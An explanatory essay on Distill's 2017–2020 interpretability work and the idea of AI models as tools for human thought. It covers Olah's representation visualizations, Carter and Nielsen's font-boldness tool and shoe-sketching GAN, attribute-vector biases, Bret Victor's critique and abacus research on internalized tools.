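# Distill and the idea of interpretability as a medium for human thought (2017 to 2020)

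## What was the Distill program, and where did its ideas come from?

Distill was an online scientific journal about machine learning, in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. It published peer-reviewed articles as web pages, many of them with interactive diagrams. According to its front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, it ran from 2016 to 2021. Much of what it published explained how and why known algorithms work. A smaller, more ambitious group of articles, from 2017 to 2020, dealt with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. Engineers mostly want interpretability for practical reasons, such as finding out why a model fails. The Distill authors wanted that too, but they also thought that a model's inner workings, shown on a screen in the right form, could become something people think with,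 much as they think with maps or algebra.

Chris Olah and Shan Carter founded the journal while working at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Olah, who has no university degree, was a research scientist, and Carter was a software engineer who drew and built many of the diagrams. Michael Nielsen, a physicist by training and then a fellow at YC Research, sat on the steering committee. Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI also sat on the committee, and his colleague Greg Brockman helped fund a prize for clear explanation, as they wrote in OpenAI's launch note, *Distill* (Brockman and Karpathy, 2017). Arvind Satyanarayan, who came from data visualization and the study of how people use computers, joined the editors in August 2018.

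The journal launched formally on March 20, 2017, after operating informally for some months. ML Anthology's *Distill 2017* lists five papers for that year. One was *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, on a way of drawing what activates a given part of a network. Another was Carter and Nielsen's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), published on December 4, which stated the larger idea most fully. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* followed in 2018 and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* in 2019. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), published on March 10, moved on from pictures of single neurons to the connections between them. By then Olah, Cammarata, Carter, Schubert and their two co-authors had all gone to OpenAI.

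### Networks, layers and neurons

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of simple steps, called layers. Training adjusts the settings of those layers until the answers come out right. Olah's *Visualizing Representations* (2015), a post on his own blog, gives a small example in which a network sorts points on a flat sheet by which of two curves they came from. With no layers between input and output, the network can only draw a straight line across the sheet, and no straight line separates these two curves. Adding a layer in the middle, called a hidden layer, lets the network bend the sheet before drawing the line.

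A neuron is a unit in a layer that computes one number, called its activation, for each input. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a blog post that accompanied the Distill article, describes neurons in the middle of an image network that detect buttons, patches of cloth or buildings. The button neuron might have an activation of 9 for a photograph of a shirt front and 0 for a photograph of open sea.

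A layer's activations, taken together, are a representation, the form that the input takes at that point in the network. Olah used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each image is a list of 784 numbers, one for each pixel. He trained a network with one hidden layer of a hundred neurons, which turned each image into a list of a hundred activations. The different digits are mixed together in the raw pixels but much further apart in the hidden layer, because the network had to separate them to classify them.

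Most of Distill's work on images concerns a single network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Google researchers built it in 2014 to sort photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet contest, and trained it on about 1.2 million labeled pictures. Given a photograph of a beagle, it returns a thousand numbers, and the one for "beagle" should be the highest. The network has some twenty layers between the photograph and that answer. The early layers respond to edges and textures and the later ones to whole objects, though no programmer specified this arrangement. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* attributes the advantage of such networks over older methods to these hidden layers, and adds that researchers had long understood little of what happens in them.

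### The augmented architect and the brick

People wanted to use machines to extend human thought long before any of these networks existed. Early computers were used for numerical calculation. ENIAC, as Carter and Nielsen recount, was built to compute artillery tables for the US Army, and machines of its kind ran jobs in batches, so no one could intervene while a job was running. In October 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed using computers to improve people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He made the proposal in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force (Engelbart, 1962). In this approach, now known as intelligence augmentation, the computer extends what a person can think and do, and the person still does the thinking.

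Engelbart illustrated the idea with an architect working at a screen three feet across. The architect specifies an excavation and watches it appear in the hillside, then adds walls, moves the whole structure five feet, and asks for the view from the road. The computer, which Engelbart calls the "clerk," calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, but it never designs the house. When the architect has finished, the drawings and the lists of considerations behind them go onto a tape, which another architect can load to explore the reasoning.

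Engelbart counted four means by which people extend their native abilities: physical artifacts, language, methods and training. He expected an improvement in any one of them to change the others. His hypothesis about why artifacts matter so much built on the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf's argument that the structure of a language limits its speakers' world view. Engelbart suggested that the physical means by which people manipulate symbols shape both their language and their capacity for thought.

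To test the point, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. His writing was slower and less precise, it grew larger when he hurried, and his untrained arm tired. He reasoned that a civilization with only brick-pencils would have kept different records and done less calculation, and that many people would have been discouraged from working out new concepts. The brick does slow writing, but its effects on a civilization are conjecture. Engelbart was open about this, assuming his hypothesis "for the sake of discussion" and asking what would follow. He also imagined a pocket device that could bring up a one-paragraph definition of anything in under three seconds, and asked, without answering, how people's vocabulary would develop and how schools would change.

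Carter and Nielsen trace the vision's influence through Alan Kay at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto and Steve Jobs at Apple to the ordinary personal computer. They also describe how research on augmentation competed with research on artificial intelligence for money and talented people. The two fields had different aims. AI researchers mostly tried to hand whole tasks over to the machine, and they judged their progress against human performance at chess or speech recognition.

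### Thoughts that people cannot think

In 1980 the mathematician Richard Hamming published an essay on why mathematics fits the physical world so well. Part of his answer was that evolution had selected minds with good models of things of roughly human size, and that it might also have left gaps in what people can think. Dogs smell odors that people cannot, he observed, so the remark "Perhaps there are thoughts we cannot think" should not surprise anyone.

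Hamming meant this as a limit, and Bret Victor, an interface designer, saw it as his job to overcome it. In his talk *Media for Thinking the Unthinkable*, Victor (2013) explained that people know about sounds they cannot hear because somebody built a tool. For example, a microphone connected to an oscilloscope shows ultrasound as a line on a screen. In his view, writing and mathematical notation similarly let people think thoughts they otherwise couldn't, and computers ought to allow far more. One of his demonstrations was an environment for designing electronic circuits that shows every voltage at once and responds as the designer adjusts the parts.

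An oscilloscope works because human eyes are already good at wavy lines, so the engineer knows what to convert the sound into. The analogy is imperfect because it is much less clear what to convert an unthinkable thought into. Olah took up this problem in January 2015 in the blog post with the two curves, most of which he wrote during an internship in Google's deep learning group. He said Nielsen's notes on Victor strongly influenced the post.

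### A telescope for data

Olah wrote that microscopes and telescopes work because a cell or a galaxy is still a visual scene, only at a different scale. Most data isn't visual. A collection of articles or a log of particle collisions may have thousands of dimensions, and people usually visualize it by reducing it to two. This loses nearly all the information, and Olah compared it to keeping only the average color of a photograph. He proposed having a neural network transform the data first, then reducing the network's representation instead of the raw data.

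Wikipedia was his best example. Three Google colleagues, Andrew Dai, Quoc Le and Greg Corrado, had trained a network to predict which words occur in a given article. To do this, the network learns a list of numbers for each article, and articles on similar subjects end up with similar lists. Olah took a random sample of articles and mapped them on a plane with t-SNE, a technique that tries to keep close neighbors close but doesn't reliably preserve other relationships. Sports, music, films, species and science formed the large regions of the map. Tennis had its own area within sports, non-Western films were separate from other films, and articles on human proteins formed their own cluster. The size of the sports region surprised Olah until he considered that athletes, teams, stadiums, seasons and tournaments tend to get an article each.

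He was not sure that the map was "terribly useful," and called it a starting point and a proof of concept. No one tested whether the map taught readers anything about Wikipedia.

Olah applied the same technique to a translation system that Ilya Sutskever and colleagues had built in 2014 out of two networks. One reads an English sentence word by word and condenses it into a single list of numbers, and the other generates a French translation from that list. When Olah mapped the lists, the sentences were grouped mainly by their first word, though one might have expected them to be grouped by meaning. On a closer look, sentences that opened with a quotation mark split further into those that continued with "I" and those that continued with "We," and sentences starting with "This" mixed with those starting with "That."

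Olah offered two explanations. He had read off the list when the system was about to produce its first French word, so the list may have stressed whatever that word required. Or the first word may simply be the hardest, since the system can use the previous word to help produce each later one. He ran no experiment to choose between them, so the plot raises the question but is weak evidence for either answer. Olah concluded that the question had taken little effort to find. He suspected that many models held similar surprises, which people missed because making the pictures was a nuisance.

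Both examples feed the comparison at the center of the post. A network, Olah wrote, is a bit like a telescope. By watching how it magnifies the sky one learns something about the telescope, and scratches on the lens show up very clearly, as the first-word effect did. But the remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars. Researchers had tried for some time to visualize networks in order to understand networks. Hardly anyone had explored the converse, using networks in order to see the data. (The thought came back a few years later as microscope AI, a proposal to train models and study their insides for knowledge about the world, without having them act.)

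Olah tried this on language as well. When a network learns to represent words as lists of numbers, the difference between the list for "woman" and the list for "man" gives a direction. In lists learned from Wikipedia, Olah found that the words furthest toward the masculine end had to do with the military, leadership and sports, and those furthest toward the feminine end had to do with reproduction, romance and healthcare. He stressed that these are facts about how people write, and that a different body of text would give different ones. He hoped that sociologists might use the technique. A designer might find a direction for boldness in a collection of fonts in a similar way.

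Olah argued that the representations networks learn are "much nicer than the original data," but that nothing in their training makes them nice for people. He admitted that he had no idea how to change that, or even what it would mean, so much depended on how the representations were displayed. He expected machine learning to move soon from data that humans understand, such as pictures and speech, to data that they do not. People would then either find a way to understand it too or leave whole kinds of perception to computers. He thought user interface could decide whether AI became "a black box or a cognitive tool that extends the human mind."

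### What makes an interface change its user

Olah's post doesn't explain how a picture on a screen can become part of someone's thinking. Nielsen addressed that question in a 2016 essay, *Thought as a Technology*, which Olah and Carter cited in their article for Distill's launch. The essay starts with MacPaint, the drawing program for the first Macintosh, which Nielsen encountered when he was eleven. Until then he had planned his computer graphics on graph paper and typed them in as numbers. With MacPaint he could fill a region with one click and undo a mistake with another, and he began to have ideas for pictures that depended on those operations.

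He argued that language works in the same way. A child learns words from other people and ends up thinking in them. Harry Beck's 1933 map of the London Underground shows how stations connect rather than exactly where they are, and people who know the map now think about the city's trains in terms of those connections. Nielsen calls such things cognitive technologies. They are made up of elements that a person can internalize and think with. In a computer program, these elements are the objects and operations available to the user. Carter and Nielsen later called them interface primitives. A typical one is the layer in Photoshop, a sheet of the image that the user can edit separately from the rest.

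Nielsen had two rules of thumb for inventing new tools for thought. One was to look for the private pictures that experts use but seldom publish. When the mathematician Andrew Gleason taught a certain kind of algebraic group, for example, he imagined its elements forming into circles, but never told his students. The other was to build a deep principle of the subject into the tool, so that learning the tool means learning the subject. Anyone who masters Photoshop has learned a lot about manipulating images, whereas one can master Microsoft Word and still write badly. Nielsen followed these rules in building two prototypes for problems in elementary mechanics, and used the second to work on a problem he hadn't known how to solve before. However, he was both the physicist and the designer, and he conceded that the first prototype was nowhere near as transformative as MacPaint.

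The essay closes by distinguishing cognitive outsourcing from cognitive transformation, a distinction that later work at Distill relies on heavily. In cognitive outsourcing, a person gets an answer from a machine, as when someone asks a search engine for the distance to the moon. In cognitive transformation, the person gains new representations and operations to think with. Nielsen admitted that transformation is hard to plan for, because nobody can describe a way of thinking that does not exist yet.

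### Research debt, and why a journal

The reason for founding a journal came from a separate complaint, about how researchers treat each other's time. Olah and Carter's *Research Debt* (2017), published two days after the launch, compares a field such as mathematics to a mountain. Each generation climbs it and lays a few stones on top, so the next has further to climb. Olah and Carter saw this climb, which people take for a rite of passage, as a debt that builds up through poor explanations, half-digested ideas and bad notation. They thought somebody could reduce it by making the ideas easier to learn.

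They illustrated the argument with rough arithmetic. If N researchers all need to understand one another, each spends some effort *a* explaining their own work and some effort *b* understanding each colleague's, for a total of about *a* + *bN* per person. Careful explanation raises *a* and lowers *b*, but only *b* is multiplied by the size of the group. With fifty colleagues, ten hours of explaining and five hours of reading per colleague come to 260 hours. If doubling the explaining to twenty hours cuts the reading to four hours per colleague, the total drops to 220. As the group grows, reading everyone's work becomes impossible, so people move into narrower specialties and the field fragments.

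On this account, explaining well is also a way of thinking well. A good abstraction or diagram improves what Olah and Carter call the user interface of an idea, which helps the person who had the idea as much as the newcomer. Making one can take as much effort and insight as the original discovery. This view connects the complaint about research debt to the older ideas of Engelbart and Victor.

Olah and Carter thought that plenty of researchers wanted to write such explanations, but that few did because universities and conferences did not count the work as research, which left it without a career path. They also considered vanity, the wish to make one's results look difficult, but mostly dismissed it. Ordinary journals also could not print interactive diagrams. In *Distill*, their launch announcement on Google's research blog, Carter and Olah (2017) therefore offered a journal, a prize,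 and software for making interactive articles. OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research supported the venture. Distill registered with the indexing services that academic publishers use, so that its articles would appear in Google Scholar and be cited like other papers. In a later farewell, the editors described the journal as an adapter between traditional and interactive publishing, but said they no longer held that theory.

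In *Distill*, the announcement he wrote for Y Combinator, Nielsen (2017) said he wanted readers, whom he preferred to call "users", to be able to change a model inside the article, test a hypothesis and see the result immediately. He also looked forward to articles in which people could do new research. The connection to intelligence augmentation was among the things that excited him most, but he left discussing it for later.

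Distill (2018) reported in *Distill Update 2018* that it had published only 12 papers by August 2018, and that they had drawn over a million readers and an average of 23 citations each. Some articles linked to notebooks, pages of live code that let readers rerun and alter an experiment. More than 6,000 people opened one, which may well be a lot for a scientific paper, but they were only about 3 percent of those who viewed the articles concerned.

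Distill articles took a lot of time to produce. The editors, all volunteers, spent 20 to 80 hours mentoring authors on a single article. In a note on his article *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, Sam Greydanus advised others to allow twice as long for writing as they would for a conference paper, and twice the usual time for review. He also said that he often learned as much from one Distill paper as from ten conference papers.

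The editors described one of the 12 papers as a case where building an interface changed its author's understanding. Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* is about momentum, a standard technique for speeding up the training of models, in which each adjustment carries over some of the speed of the last. Goh turned specialists' mental picture of why this helps into an interactive diagram. According to the editors, he found while building it that the picture was incomplete in places, because momentum evened out the system's behavior in ways he had not foreseen. This is a single anecdote about an expert who built the tool himself.

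## How could a generative model's internal variables become tools for thinking?

Goh built his diagram from a mental picture that specialists already had. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen asked whether a trained model could supply the material for tools for thinking. A network that can produce letters or pictures of shoes must have learned a compact way to describe them. If people could access and adjust that description, they might gain operations that no programmer had thought of writing. Carter and Nielsen called this artificial intelligence augmentation (AIA), the use of AI systems to help develop new methods of intelligence augmentation, and expected a research field to form around it. They argued mostly from working examples, chiefly a tool for varying fonts.

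### Forty numbers for a letter

The tool shows a letter and lets the user make it bolder, more slanted or narrower. Users can also make their own controls. To make one for serifs, the small strokes at the ends of letters, they drag five to ten fonts without serifs into one box and five to ten with serifs into another. A model running in the web browser then calculates how to move any starting font in either direction.

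Each letter is an image of 64 by 64 pixels, so describing it pixel by pixel takes 4,096 numbers. Almost all possible settings of those numbers look like static. The tool instead uses a generative model, a program that has learned from examples to produce new things of the same kind. This one, which James Wexler trained, turns just 40 numbers, called latent variables, into all 4,096 pixels. Changing these 40 numbers changes the font. The set of all their possible settings is the model's latent space. It has 40 dimensions, but one can picture it as a map on which every point is a font and nearby points are similar fonts.

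Wexler's model is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder reads an image and picks out a small region of latent space for it. The decoder takes a point from that region and tries to redraw the image. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, give the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = −E[log p(x|z)] + D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

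Here x is the image, z is a point in latent space, and q(z|x) is the region the encoder assigns to x. The first term is large when the decoder redraws the image badly. The second measures how much that region differs from p(z), usually a plain bell curve around the center of the space. With the first term alone, the encoder could scatter the fonts anywhere and leave meaningless gaps between them. The second term packs them together, so a point halfway between two fonts usually produces another font.

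The training fonts came from the programmer Erik Bernhardsson. In *Analyzing 50k fonts using deep neural networks*, Bernhardsson (2016) describes collecting 56,443 fonts from "various sketchy places" on the web, each with 62 characters (the capitals, the small letters and the ten digits). Most had no separate small letters, some produced rectangles in place of missing characters, and one had a Power Ranger for the letter "c." The average of all the fonts was still legible. Bernhardsson trained his own network on the collection, also with 40 numbers per font, and found that he could move smoothly from one font to another or create new fonts by picking random numbers.

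Carter and Nielsen compared such models to scientific theories. A lump of matter contains about 10²³ molecules, yet physicists can describe much of its behavior with a few variables, such as temperature and pressure. Sometimes they can use those variables to predict a phase of matter that nobody has seen, as they did with Bose-Einstein condensation in 1924. A font model also replaces many numbers with a few, and it can produce fonts that weren't among its examples. An ideal one would have a setting for every imaginable font. Wexler's model was far from that, and Carter and Nielsen pointed out that it often left the tail off the capital "Q."

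### Adding boldness

To make the bold control, the tool averages the latent variables of the fonts the user has chosen as bold, then subtracts the average for the fonts chosen as not bold. The result is a list of 40 numbers called the bolding vector. Adding a little of it to any font's latent variables should make that font a little bolder, and the slider sets how much to add.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with two latent variables instead of 40. Suppose the bold examples average (1.2, 0.4) and the others average (0.2, 0.1). The bolding vector is the difference, (1.0, 0.3). If a user starts with a font at (−0.5, 0.6) and adds half of the vector, (0.5, 0.15), the result is (0.0, 0.75), and the decoder draws the letter for that point. The calculation includes no rules about strokes or edges, so the letter becomes bolder only because of how the decoder turns points into pictures.

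Such a direction is called an attribute vector, and the method comes from Larsen and colleagues. They trained a model on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of faces, without using its labels. Afterward they used the labels to average the latent variables of faces with a feature, such as eyeglasses or bangs, and subtracted the average for faces without it. When they added the vector for bangs to a face, the new hair matched the old in color and texture.

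Carter and Nielsen used a form of addition that preserves length, rather than plain addition, because all the latent vectors in the font model have the same length. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) explains why length can matter. In a space of 100 dimensions where each variable follows a standard bell curve, nearly every random point lies about 10 units from the center, because the squared distance is a sum of 100 terms that average 1. Halfway along a straight line between two such points, the distance drops to about 7. Hardly any training examples lie there, and the pictures generated from that region are weak. White instead moved between points along an arc that stays about as far from the center as the points themselves.

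Carter and Nielsen were most interested in how much better the results were than simple thickening. They compared the real bold versions of the typefaces Georgia and Helvetica with the output of a naive program that adds a rim of pixels around every edge of a letter. In the Georgia example, the designer had barely changed the left stroke and had greatly widened the right one, but only on one side. The real bold letters were no taller than the regular ones, while the naive program's letters had grown in every direction.

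The capital "A" shows the difference best. Naive thickening soon fills in the small triangle at the top, which makes the letter hard to read. Professional designers keep the triangle open, and so does the font tool, which moves the crossbar down and thickens the strokes more slowly on the inside than on the outside. The model learned this rule and others, such as keeping a letter's height roughly constant, from the fonts in its training set. Carter and Nielsen thought that writing all of these rules into a conventional program would take immense work. They showed only a few letters and did not count how often the model followed such rules across the alphabet, but readers can check those letters by eye.

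The essay also gives examples of how the same sliders could change a face's expression, the tone of a sentence by Jane Austen, and the chemical properties of a molecule.

### Sketching a shoe

Sliders work well for qualities that have names. A shopper who wants the same shoe with a slightly different top may find it easier to draw the change, but most people cannot edit a photograph without making it look wrong. Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold*, built a tool that turns a user's rough strokes into a plausible shoe. This tool is the other main example in the Distill essay.

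The tool relies on a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns latent variables into images, and the discriminator tries to distinguish those images from real photographs. Zhu and colleagues trained one on 50,000 pictures of shoes from the online store Zappos. Their generator takes 100 latent variables and produces a small color image. The interactive version is called an iGAN.

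Whatever shoe is on the screen corresponds to some point z₀ in latent space. When the user paints part of it black, the program looks for a new point z whose shoe is black in that place and which is still close to z₀, so that the rest of the shoe doesn't change too much. It does so by making this sum small:

Σ ‖f(G(z)) − v‖² + λ‖z − z₀‖²

In the first part, v is what the user asked for at each marked spot, and f(G(z)) is what the new image has there. The second part penalizes distance from the starting point, weighted by λ, which Zhu and colleagues set to 5.

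An invented example with one latent variable shows how the two parts balance. Suppose the variable is the height of the heel, now 1, and the user draws a stroke at height 3. If the stroke covers a single pixel, the program minimizes (z − 3)² + 5(z − 1)², and the best answer is about 1.3, only slightly above the current height. If it covers 20 pixels, the first term counts 20 times and the best answer is 2.6. A longer stroke therefore brings the heel closer to 3, but never all the way.

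Each update takes 50 to 100 milliseconds, so the picture changes while the user draws. The program also tries 64 slightly different starting points and offers the nine best results. Some of its changes go well beyond the user's instructions. In one demonstration, filling in the sole made the entire shoe narrower and sleeker. Black piping appeared along the top of the white sole, and red spread over the whole upper. With a model trained on outdoor photographs, a user could produce a landscape by sketching green grass, the outline of a mountain, blue sky and some snow.

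Zhu and colleagues asked online workers whether various images looked realistic. The workers accepted 91.5 percent of real photographs and 14.3 percent of the GAN's own output. They accepted 48.7 percent of images in which the program had applied the GAN's change of shape to the original photograph, and 25.9 percent when it had applied changes of both shape and color. The study did not test whether the people making the images learned anything about shoes. Carter and Nielsen considered the picture quality irrelevant, since better generative models were already available by the time they wrote.

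"Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence" also briefly mentioned several other projects. Sketch-rnn was a neural network that helped people draw. Another model could interpolate between two musical phrases, so a musician could hear the phrases in between. The Wekinator, an older system, let people build new musical instruments by giving it examples.

### What goes wrong with attribute vectors

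Carter and Nielsen acknowledged the font tool's defects. When a user pushed the boldness far enough, the edges of the letter became rough and its serifs began to disappear. Carter and Nielsen did not explain the missing tail on the "Q," but Bernhardsson's experience with his own network suggests a cause. That network had trouble with thin lines. If it drew a line a few pixels out of place, it was penalized for both the misplaced ink and the missing ink, while leaving the space white brought only half the penalty. Wexler's model may have left out the tail for the same reason, because the tail was short and its position was unpredictable.

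The examples used to compute a vector can cause a different kind of failure. A vector for smiling, computed from photographs of faces, can also make faces look more feminine. Larsen and colleagues had already warned that the method would have trouble with attributes that tend to occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick. White encountered the problem in an online service that added or removed smiles in people's pictures, where removing a smile also made the face more masculine.

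By White's count, 31 percent of the CelebA photographs show smiling women, 17 percent smiling men, 27 percent women who are not smiling, and 25 percent men who are not smiling. Women are therefore about 65 percent of the smiling faces but 52 percent of the others. If a smile moves men and women by the same amount in latent space, subtracting the average non-smiling face from the average smiling face gives the smile plus about an eighth of the difference between a typical woman's face and a typical man's. White fixed this by duplicating pictures until women made up the same share of both groups.

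That only works when someone has labeled the attribute that needs balancing. White also tried to sharpen blurry pictures by subtracting a vector for blur, and found that they became brighter. The people who had labeled the collection apparently tended to call dark pictures blurry, and there was no label for brightness. He avoided this problem by blurring a set of pictures himself and comparing the latent variables before and after. Both biases were easy to correct once he had noticed them. Carter and Nielsen worried about biases that nobody notices, because they saw no way to be sure that an audit had found everything. Some newer tools let the designer specify in advance which properties must stay the same, though someone still has to think of those properties. *Measured Sliders* (2026), for example, defines a control by measuring the finished image, and names the properties that the control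 should leave unchanged.

Even with perfectly balanced examples, it is unclear why a single vector should suit every font. Designers embolden serif and sans-serif type quite differently, so the two probably need different moves in latent space. Carter and Nielsen suggested training a second model on pairs of light and bold fonts to compute a separate move for each starting point. They thought attribute vectors were unlikely to last, but expected the interfaces built on them to carry over to later methods.

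They were right about the interfaces. Sliders for editing images are still an active subject, and *SliderEdit++* (2026) traces them to the latent directions of early generative models. But attribute vectors have lasted too, mainly in language models. Researchers average a model's activations over texts that show some behavior, subtract the average over texts that don't, and add the difference, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model generates text. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) describes this as the most common way to build a steering vector, and applies the same method to a network that generates particle-physics data.

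Researchers also know more about when the recipe works. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows that if every pair of examples differs by the same vector, the average difference recovers that vector exactly. Carter and Nielsen doubted this assumption, and in practice it holds for only some behaviors. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested 36 sets of questions about a chatbot's behavior and personality, and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs pointed in similar directions. When they did not, a single direction seemed to approximate the model's representation poorly. The equivalent check for fonts would be to compare the bolding vectors of serif and sans-serif type.

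### Operations that people can think with

Carter and Nielsen wanted the font tool to change how designers think, not merely save them labor. Nielsen called this cognitive transformation, as opposed to outsourcing. Someone who has learned Photoshop can think "let's apply the clone stamp to that layer," which would have meant nothing before the program existed. Carter and Nielsen saw the font tool and the iGAN as more like Photoshop than like an oracle that people consult for answers.

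Carter and Nielsen's most concrete example was shoes. Most people who aren't designers think about shoes in terms like "size 11, black." They may occasionally want the top a little higher and sleeker, but they get little practice thinking that way and seldom see what the change would look like. With the iGAN, they could make the change and see the result at once. Carter and Nielsen suggested that after a while people would start to think about shoes in terms of changes, such as adding a heel or a highlight, and would develop favorite combinations and swap ideas with friends.

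In 1637, Descartes changed how people thought about geometry and algebra by showing how to turn each into the other. Such inventions used to be rare, and people had to come up with each one themselves. Carter and Nielsen made the new claim that a trained model could contribute. It might find regularities in a subject that a designer could then turn into objects and operations for other people to learn. They contrasted this with two common visions of the future, one in which computers keep improving while people remain much the same, and another in which engineers alter the brain itself. They also imagined a loop in which better ways of thinking would help people build better AI, but called it "extremely speculative."

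The font tool is good evidence for part of this argument. Its model learned a rule of type design, and its interface let people apply it. But Carter and Nielsen reported no study of anyone using the tool. Their idea that users would absorb the operation and then have thoughts they could not have had before is an inference from Photoshop and language. Boldness was also a familiar idea. The boxes that let users define their own qualities by collecting examples come closer to a new kind of operation.

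Carter and Nielsen did not expect powerful new representations to feel familiar. Their main example was quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. In the 1940s Julian Schwinger and Sin-Itiro Tomonaga each worked it out in conventional algebra, while Richard Feynman used odd diagrams of interacting particles. When Schwinger and Feynman presented their work at a workshop in 1948, the audience acclaimed Schwinger but understood little of Feynman's presentation. The two approaches turned out to be mathematically equivalent, but physicists gradually found the diagrams more powerful, and people at other universities came to suspect Schwinger's students at Harvard of using them in secret.

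Carter and Nielsen argued that a new representation shows relationships people have never seen, and that a good one leaves out what is familiar so the new relationships stand out. They therefore objected to the usual advice that an interface should be simple and immediately usable. An interface made of conventional parts is easy to learn because there is little new to learn from it. They compared using one to reading a formulaic romance novel.

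Feynman's diagrams are a hand-picked success, however. Physicists have surely forgotten, with good reason, many notations that seemed just as strange in 1948, and Carter and Nielsen agreed that strangeness has no value in itself. The argument explains why a first impression, or a short test with novices, might undervalue a good tool, but a designer can't use it to tell in those early years whether a baffling interface will prove useful.

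Carter and Nielsen said the strangeness should serve Nielsen's earlier aim of building a subject's deep principles into the tool. His first mechanics prototype, on his website Cognitive Medium, had tried to do this for the conservation of energy. Students usually meet the principle as an equation, ½mv² + U(x) = constant, which doesn't show the motion. Nielsen drew it as a surface, with the particle's position, speed and path all visible. The font tool falls short of this because its rule about the enclosed space in an "A" is, as Carter and Nielsen admitted, "merely implicit in the model," and nothing on the screen points it out. They hoped that future models would identify the principles they had learned and find ways to show them to the user.

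### Bret Victor's reply

Before publishing, Carter and Nielsen sent a draft to Victor, whose talk on unthinkable thoughts had helped inspire this line of work. In *Is this the civilization we really want?*, an email dated November 18, Victor (2017) told them he was opposed. He went through the draft passage by passage and complained mainly that the tools did not make their users wiser.

One example was the draft's discussion of the letter "A", which claimed that the model had inferred the principle of preserving the enclosed space and that the interface made "this" available to the user. Victor asked whether "this" meant the bolded letter or the principle. He did not accept that a tool augments intelligence if it develops its own understanding and passes none of it on. He thought designers should ask, "does it grow the person?" He borrowed Alan Kay's analogy that a prosthesis on a healthy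 limb makes the limb wither, whereas a bicycle amplifies what the body can already do. He also cited *Simulation and Its Discontents*, by the sociologist Sherry Turkle, for its accounts of students and professionals who worked faster with computational tools but understood less.

Victor also objected that a model trained only on the pixels of 50,000 fonts has no access to the associations that fonts carry. When he was new at Apple, he used the typeface Optima in a design, and his boss told him to stop because Apple was not an Italian restaurant or the Munich Olympics. Victor thought a good book or class would do more for someone's "font intelligence," since it could train the eye and explain what skilled designers care about. In his opinion, the tool "generates ugly fonts for ordinary people who don't know any better."

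Victor thought the shoe and landscape tools let people select rather than create. Zhu and colleagues were pleased that their program kept users from "falling off" the set of natural-looking images, but Victor considered falling off the essence of invention and thought a tool for augmenting intelligence ought to help people do it. Carter and Nielsen discuss in the essay whether such tools can yield anything but clichés. Victor also doubted the hope that models would one day discover deep principles, recognize them and present them to people. "With all this AI, I'm not sure what's left for IA [intelligence augmentation] here," he said, because he thought the models would then be doing the most valuable part of the work.

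The essay came out 16 days later. In it, Carter and Nielsen thanked Victor, among others, for conversations and feedback, but they left most of the passages he had criticized almost unchanged. They do agree with him on one point in the published version, that in activities such as storytelling the process often matters more than the product.

Victor's objection to the font tool is strong, because a person could use it for an hour, get a good bold "A," and never notice what happened to the crossbar. But his standard may be too strict in one respect. People learn the grammar of their first language without anyone stating the rules, and most could not state them. Someone who watched a few hundred letters grow bolder might pick up a designer's habits in a similar way. An experiment could test this by checking what users can do afterward.

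### Can anyone measure whether a tool has become part of someone's thinking?

The simplest way to test whether people have internalized a tool is to take it away. Psych of Tech's *Cognitive Artifacts* (2019) connects Carter and Nielsen's argument to a distinction drawn by the mathematical biologist David Krakauer. Some tools, such as GPS navigation and electronic calculators, make people more capable while they have them but leave them no better, or even worse, without them. With other tools, people keep some of the ability after the tool is gone. Krakauer's example is the abacus, which psychologists have studied closely enough to show what good evidence of internalization looks like.

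In several Asian countries, children who have learned to calculate on an abacus go on to do it by moving imagined beads. In *Learning Mathematics in a Visuo-Spatial Format*, Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2016) followed 204 children for three years at a school for low-income families in Vadodara, India. They randomly assigned about half to three hours a week of abacus training, first with a physical abacus and then increasingly without one. The rest spent the same time on extra conventional mathematics. By the end, the abacus group was ahead in arithmetic by a substantial 0.6 standard deviations. The advantage was smaller on one standardized test and not reliable on another.

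Researchers test whether people think with an imagined abacus by having them calculate while doing something else, since better arithmetic alone would not show that the children were doing so. Most adults do arithmetic partly in words, so talking while calculating disrupts it badly. Frank and Barner (2012), in *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus*, found that talking disrupted practiced users of the mental abacus much less than it disrupted other people. Their results also suggested that these users held the imagined abacus in mind one column at a time. *Abacus in the Brain* describes a skilled user who temporarily lost her mental abacus after a stroke. While it was gone, she relied on language to calculate, and as it returned, her brain activity shifted from language areas back to visual and spatial ones.

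So a tool can become part of how people think, and researchers can detect the change. In the abacus study, children learned a new way of doing arithmetic, which is roughly what Carter and Nielsen meant by a new operation. But Barner and colleagues found no improvement in general abilities such as working memory, and the children who gained most had started with better spatial memory. Learning the method also took years of regular practice, whereas a visitor to the Distill page might have spent a few minutes with the font tool.

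A similar experiment on the font tool would not be hard to design. One group of beginners could use the tool for several weeks while another practiced with ordinary software, then both groups could draw bold letters by hand. If the first group left more room inside the "A" than the second, they would have learned the rule, even if they couldn't put it into words. Researchers could also test whether the first group noticed problems in other people's lettering that the second group missed.

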